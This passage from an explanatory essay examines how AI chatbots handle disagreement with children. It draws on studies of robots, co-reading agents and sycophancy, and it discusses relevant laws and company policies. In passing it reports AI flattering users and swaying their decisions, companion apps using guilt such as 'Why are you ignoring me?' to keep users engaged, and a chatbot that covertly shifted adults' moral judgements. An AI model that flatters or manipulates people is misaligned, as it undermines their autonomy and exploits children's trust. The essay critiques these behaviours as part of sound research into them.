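| Sends the child back to people | Suggests asking the rest of the team first | The people around him may be unkind or unavailable |
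| Is a tool with no persona | Writes the message without comment | Nobody objects |

Politeness is probably the easiest to build in, and Alexa already has a feature that praises children for it. Small studies suggest that such features get people to say "please" more often, but not that they make anyone more considerate. An AI can also be polite itself, which sets an example without demanding courtesy that nobody owes a machine. In research described by BOLD, a website about children's development and learning, Norwegian parents complained that conversational AI doesn't say "please" or "thank you".

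### Courtesy towards a servant

Navon (2021), in *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, argues for courtesy towards humanlike robots. Immanuel Kant thought that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people, and Navon believes cruelty to humanlike robots could have the same effect. But Navon also worries that people who treat robots as companions will lose their appreciation of real relationships.

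Navon's solution draws on the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, who urged slave owners to go beyond what the law required by speaking calmly to their slaves, not humiliating them and listening to their complaints. For robots, this would mean saying "please" and "thank you" and never shouting at them or hitting them. But Navon also wants owners to keep thinking of the robot as a slave. Anyone who began to take it for a real companion would then have to admit to being a slaveholder, and Navon expects this discomfort to remind them that it is a machine.

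Navon considers two other solutions and finds them impractical. Jordan Wales suggests that people redirect their sympathy for a robot to the unknown people whose conversations shaped its personality, as someone eating a biscuit might think of the baker. Navon replies that few people could do this in everyday life. Raffaele Rodogno suggests that people could feel for a robot pet as they do for Anna Karenina, without believing in it. Navon objects that a novel ends and its story exists only in the reader's mind, while a robot moves around the house and responds.

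Navon's own proposal has a similar problem when the owner is a child. It asks her to be kind to something while thinking of it as a slave, which is an odd way to teach her not to dominate others. Navon discusses how slavery corrupts owners, quoting Frederick Douglass, who had been enslaved, on how owning slaves turned a kind woman cruel. Navon blames the belief that owners had to treat slaves as less than human, and argues that an obedient machine never gives its owner a reason to use force. For a child, however, constant obedience is the problem. Maimonides's advice to listen to complaints might help her most, but she can't practice it with a machine that never complains.

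### Protests and reasons

The children didn't find all of Robovie's complaints equally convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that 88% agreed that stopping the game was unfair to Robovie. Just over half thought it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, even though it had said that it was scared and that its feelings were hurt. The comparison is rough, since losing a turn is different from being put in a closet, but it suggests that an appeal to the rules of a game can persuade children at least as well as an appeal to feelings.

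An AI that protests by saying its feelings are hurt can also teach children to give in to machines that use such claims to manipulate them. A girl who learns to stop when a robot says she has hurt it may find it harder to leave a companion app that says it will be lonely without her. *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery, 2024) includes "Why are you ignoring me?" among its examples of emotional manipulation.

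They argue that developers pay too much attention to whether an AI's words are helpful, honest and harmless in general, and too little to how it treats a particular person. Drawing partly on self-determination theory, they propose that an AI should support people's sense of autonomy, competence and self-worth. For example, it should let users weigh their options and ask questions, and it should take what they say seriously.

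This allows for disagreement. Alberts and colleagues count patronising flattery as a way of treating adults like children. By the same reasoning, an AI that praises everything Sam decides isn't taking him seriously. If it tells him why the message is unfair and listens to his answer, it treats him as someone who can think about reasons.

The proposed duties need some changes before they apply to children. They call for an AI to wait until users request extra help, but a boy about to send a cruel message is unlikely to ask for a second opinion. They are also described largely in terms of how people feel, but Nora felt free and capable when her chatbot helped her give up the violin, even though it hadn't helped her think. And they call for an AI to treat users as capable equals, which is right for adults but can't be entirely right for a six-year-old.

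The study of dating advice comes closest to testing this design, though it measured only how teenagers rated the answers. Testers could also check whether an AI responds to reasons, by adapting the method that Mock and colleagues used with simulated teenagers. They would take a conversation up to the point where the AI objects and continue it in two ways. In one version, Sam would repeat his order more angrily. In the other, he would add that Omar had missed the penalty on purpose to help a friend on the other team. The AI should change its answer much more often when Sam gives this reason.

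Asking for Omar's side has a different weakness, which is that the AI has only Sam's account. It can ask what Omar might say but shouldn't claim to know. The question is also wrong for some children. If a girl says that classmates have been hitting her, she needs help, and asking her to see things from their side could make her think she deserved it. An AI would have to find out what had happened before choosing this approach, and a child may be too frightened to tell it.

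### An AI that gets families talking

Researchers have tested the fifth design more directly than the others, though with younger children. In *Rosita Reads With My Family* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023), the bilingual e-book character Rosita, a Sesame Street puppet from Mexico, asks two questions after each page. One is for the child and has a right answer, such as what food the characters are going to make. If the child gets it wrong, Rosita asks again in simpler words and then explains. The other question is for the family, such as what they like to cook at home. After asking it, Rosita says nothing more until somebody touches the screen.

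Eighteen Latino parents each read the book with a child aged three to six, and the researchers analysed 17 of the sessions. After questions for the child, most exchanges were between the child and Rosita. After family questions, parents mostly led the conversation. In one session, Rosita started a small disagreement between a child and her parent but took no part in it. The child asked what her parent liked to eat, heard "rice and beans", and objected that she had thought the parent liked Mexican food. The parent explained that rice and beans are Mexican food.

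In *A Home Study of Parent-Child Co-Reading with a Bilingual Conversational Agent* (2024), He, Levine and colleagues then lent the system to five families for a week. The table shows who did the talking.

| Share of the family's remarks | After questions for the child | After questions for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 73% | 39% |
| Parents | 23% | 52% |
| Brothers and sisters | 5% | 9% |

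When no parent was there, siblings often discussed the questions with each other. The families read with Rosita nearly eight times on average, more than the researchers had suggested. A later study of 15 families, *Promoting parent-child shared reading with a bilingual conversational agent*, also lasted a week and again found that Rosita prompted family conversations.

These results show that an AI can hand a conversation over to people, but none of the studies reports a comparison group that read an ordinary picture book, so we can't tell whether families talked more than they would have with one. The handover also didn't always work. Xu and colleagues saw a few parents simply repeat Rosita's question and press for more detail, which usually produced one-word answers. They suggest that these parents may have been unsure of their role. Lin, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2022), who also studied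 parents and children reading with a virtual character in *What color are the fish's scales?*, likewise conclude that designers need to make the character's role clear.

With Rosita, a parent also sat beside the child. A fifteen-year-old who talks to a chatbot in bed at midnight has nobody to turn to at that moment, and if she says she can't talk to her mother, the AI should accept this may be true. It could help her think of an aunt, a teacher or a friend to talk to instead, and plan what to say. If it just tells her to speak to a trusted adult whenever she raises something difficult, she may stop telling it anything.

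### A tool without a persona

An AI with no name, face or feelings would be harder to mistake for a friend. Navon notes that such a design would defeat the purpose of a companion robot, but most children use chatbots for schoolwork, which doesn't require a companion. Alberts and colleagues suggest that menus and buttons sometimes serve people better than conversation, because users can see their options and don't feel judged.

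An AI without a persona can still flatter children, though. Cheng and colleagues found that an AI's approval swayed adults just as much when its tone wasn't warm or humanlike. A plain tool that tells a girl she was right might even seem more objective than a cartoon panda that says the same. A persona probably contributes more to emotional dependence than to flattery, so developers would need to address the two problems separately.

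An AI designed as a plain tool, with no name and no claim to feelings, can still disagree with a child. It could tell Sam that the message seems unfair to Omar and ask what happened. This design looks the most promising because it avoids both of the problems Kahn describes and gives Sam an objection to answer. But Sam wouldn't be arguing with someone who has something to lose, so the AI should also encourage him to talk to Omar.

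### Who decides when to contradict a child

Companies currently decide whether and how their models disagree with children through the training and instructions they give them. They know their systems best and may be liable for harm the systems cause. But they also want users to come back, and the adults in Cheng's experiments were more inclined to return to an AI that approved of them.

Parents have a strong claim because they know the child and are responsible for her. In interviews reported in BOLD, parents in Norway, the United States and Japan were uneasy about leaving social and emotional learning to technology. Many preferred to practise these skills with their children themselves.

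Children have their own rights under the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, including the right to express their views on matters that affect them and the right to freedom of thought and religion. The convention also requires governments to respect parents' guidance, in keeping with the child's growing abilities. Designers also have a practical reason to consult children. The BOLD team asked teenagers in the United States and Nepal to continue sentences such as "At school, the teenager…", and gave language models the same openings. Problems such as bullying or mental illness appeared in about 30% of the models' responses for the American cases and 13% for the Nepali ones, while the teenagers mostly described ordinary days. A chatbot with such a gloomy picture of school might contradict a girl who says, correctly, that her friends were only teasing.

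Governments can set minimum standards that apply regardless of what companies or parents prefer. But a government that chose which opinions chatbots contradict could use that power to spread propaganda to children.

These claims conflict less if we separate disagreements by subject. An AI needs nobody's permission to tell a child that 7 times 8 is 56. If she is planning to hurt someone, the AI should object, and neither her parents nor the company should be able to turn that off. Parents can reasonably decide whether it supports their rules about bedtime. The child should increasingly decide which friends to keep and what to believe, and an AI can test her reasons on those questions without trying to settle them.

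### A daughter, her father and a chatbot

Suppose thirteen-year-old Clara argues with her father about immigration. He wants the country to admit fewer people because he thinks that newcomers lower wages and that a government owes more to its own citizens. Clara thinks that the country should take in anyone in need and that her father is heartless. She asks a chatbot which of them is right.

If the chatbot says Clara is right, it flatters her and sides against her father, who isn't there to answer. If it says her father is right, it gives his opinion the backing of a seemingly neutral adviser. If it refuses to discuss politics, she learns nothing and may ask a less careful app.

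The chatbot could instead split Clara's question into parts. Whether immigration lowers wages is a matter of evidence, so the chatbot should report what researchers have found, including where they disagree, even if the answer is awkward for Clara. Whether a government owes more to its own citizens is a question of value, so the chatbot could give the best reasons on each side. It could also ask Clara whether she would help her own brother before a stranger, and if so, whether the same holds for countries. She might start to reason about this by answering that a brother is different because she knows him.

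The third question is whether her father is heartless. The chatbot should challenge this claim, because his opinion about immigration doesn't show that he is, and the chatbot has heard only Clara's account of the argument. It could suggest that she ask him what would change his mind, and think about what would change hers.

If Clara presses the AI for a verdict on the question of value, it has good reason to hold back, because a chatbot instructed to change adults' moral judgements did so without their noticing. The AI should tell her that it is leaving the question to her, without pretending that all answers are equally good.

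A chatbot should not always hold back. If Clara's father had said that some ethnic group deserves no legal rights, a chatbot that balanced both sides would fail her and the people he was talking about. If they had argued about religion and he had threatened to hit her for leaving the faith, her safety would matter more than the debate. Companies have to decide which views are open to reasonable disagreement, and that is itself a value judgement. They should publish how they make it so that parents and teenagers can object.

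Clara's father may also want a say. It seems reasonable for him to decide whether an eight-year-old uses a chatbot, but less so as she gets older. He shouldn't be able to secretly set the chatbot to favour his opinions, because Clara would think she was getting independent advice. He can argue for those opinions himself. If he could read everything she asked, she might stop asking about anything they disagree on.

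### Laws and company policies

Current rules deal much more with disclosure, time limits and dangerous content than with whether AI agrees with children. California's governor approved the state legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243) in October 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*.

The law requires a company that knows a user is a minor to tell them that they are talking to AI, according to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. During continuing conversations, the company must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that companies must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors and have procedures for dealing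 with talk of suicide.

A girl who chats for 40 minutes every night might never see the three-hour reminder, and a company that doesn't know her age isn't required to show her one. The reminder also does little about flattery, which swayed the adults in Cheng's experiments even when they knew it came from an AI.

In September 2026, California's governor signed more laws on children's internet use, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). New California laws usually take effect the following January, so the limits may not apply yet. They could reduce displacement, but a chatbot can flatter a child just as well in a short session.

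In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI for comment, which addressed dependence more directly. The draft barred companies from designing AI to replace social contact or encourage dependence, and required a guardian's consent before a company offered emotional companionship to a minor.

Character.AI took the most drastic step of any company by restricting open-ended chat for under-18s, which removes the flattery but also the support that some isolated teenagers found there. In December 2025, OpenAI instead added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should act. These include encouraging teenagers to seek support offline and treating them neither as small children nor as adults. Under the Model Spec, models should also avoid being sycophantic towards users of any age.

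It would be hard to write a law requiring chatbots to disagree, because the right amount of disagreement depends on what the child has said. Regulators could more easily require companies to publish how often their chatbots give in when a child keeps pushing without offering a new reason. Testers can already measure something close to this.
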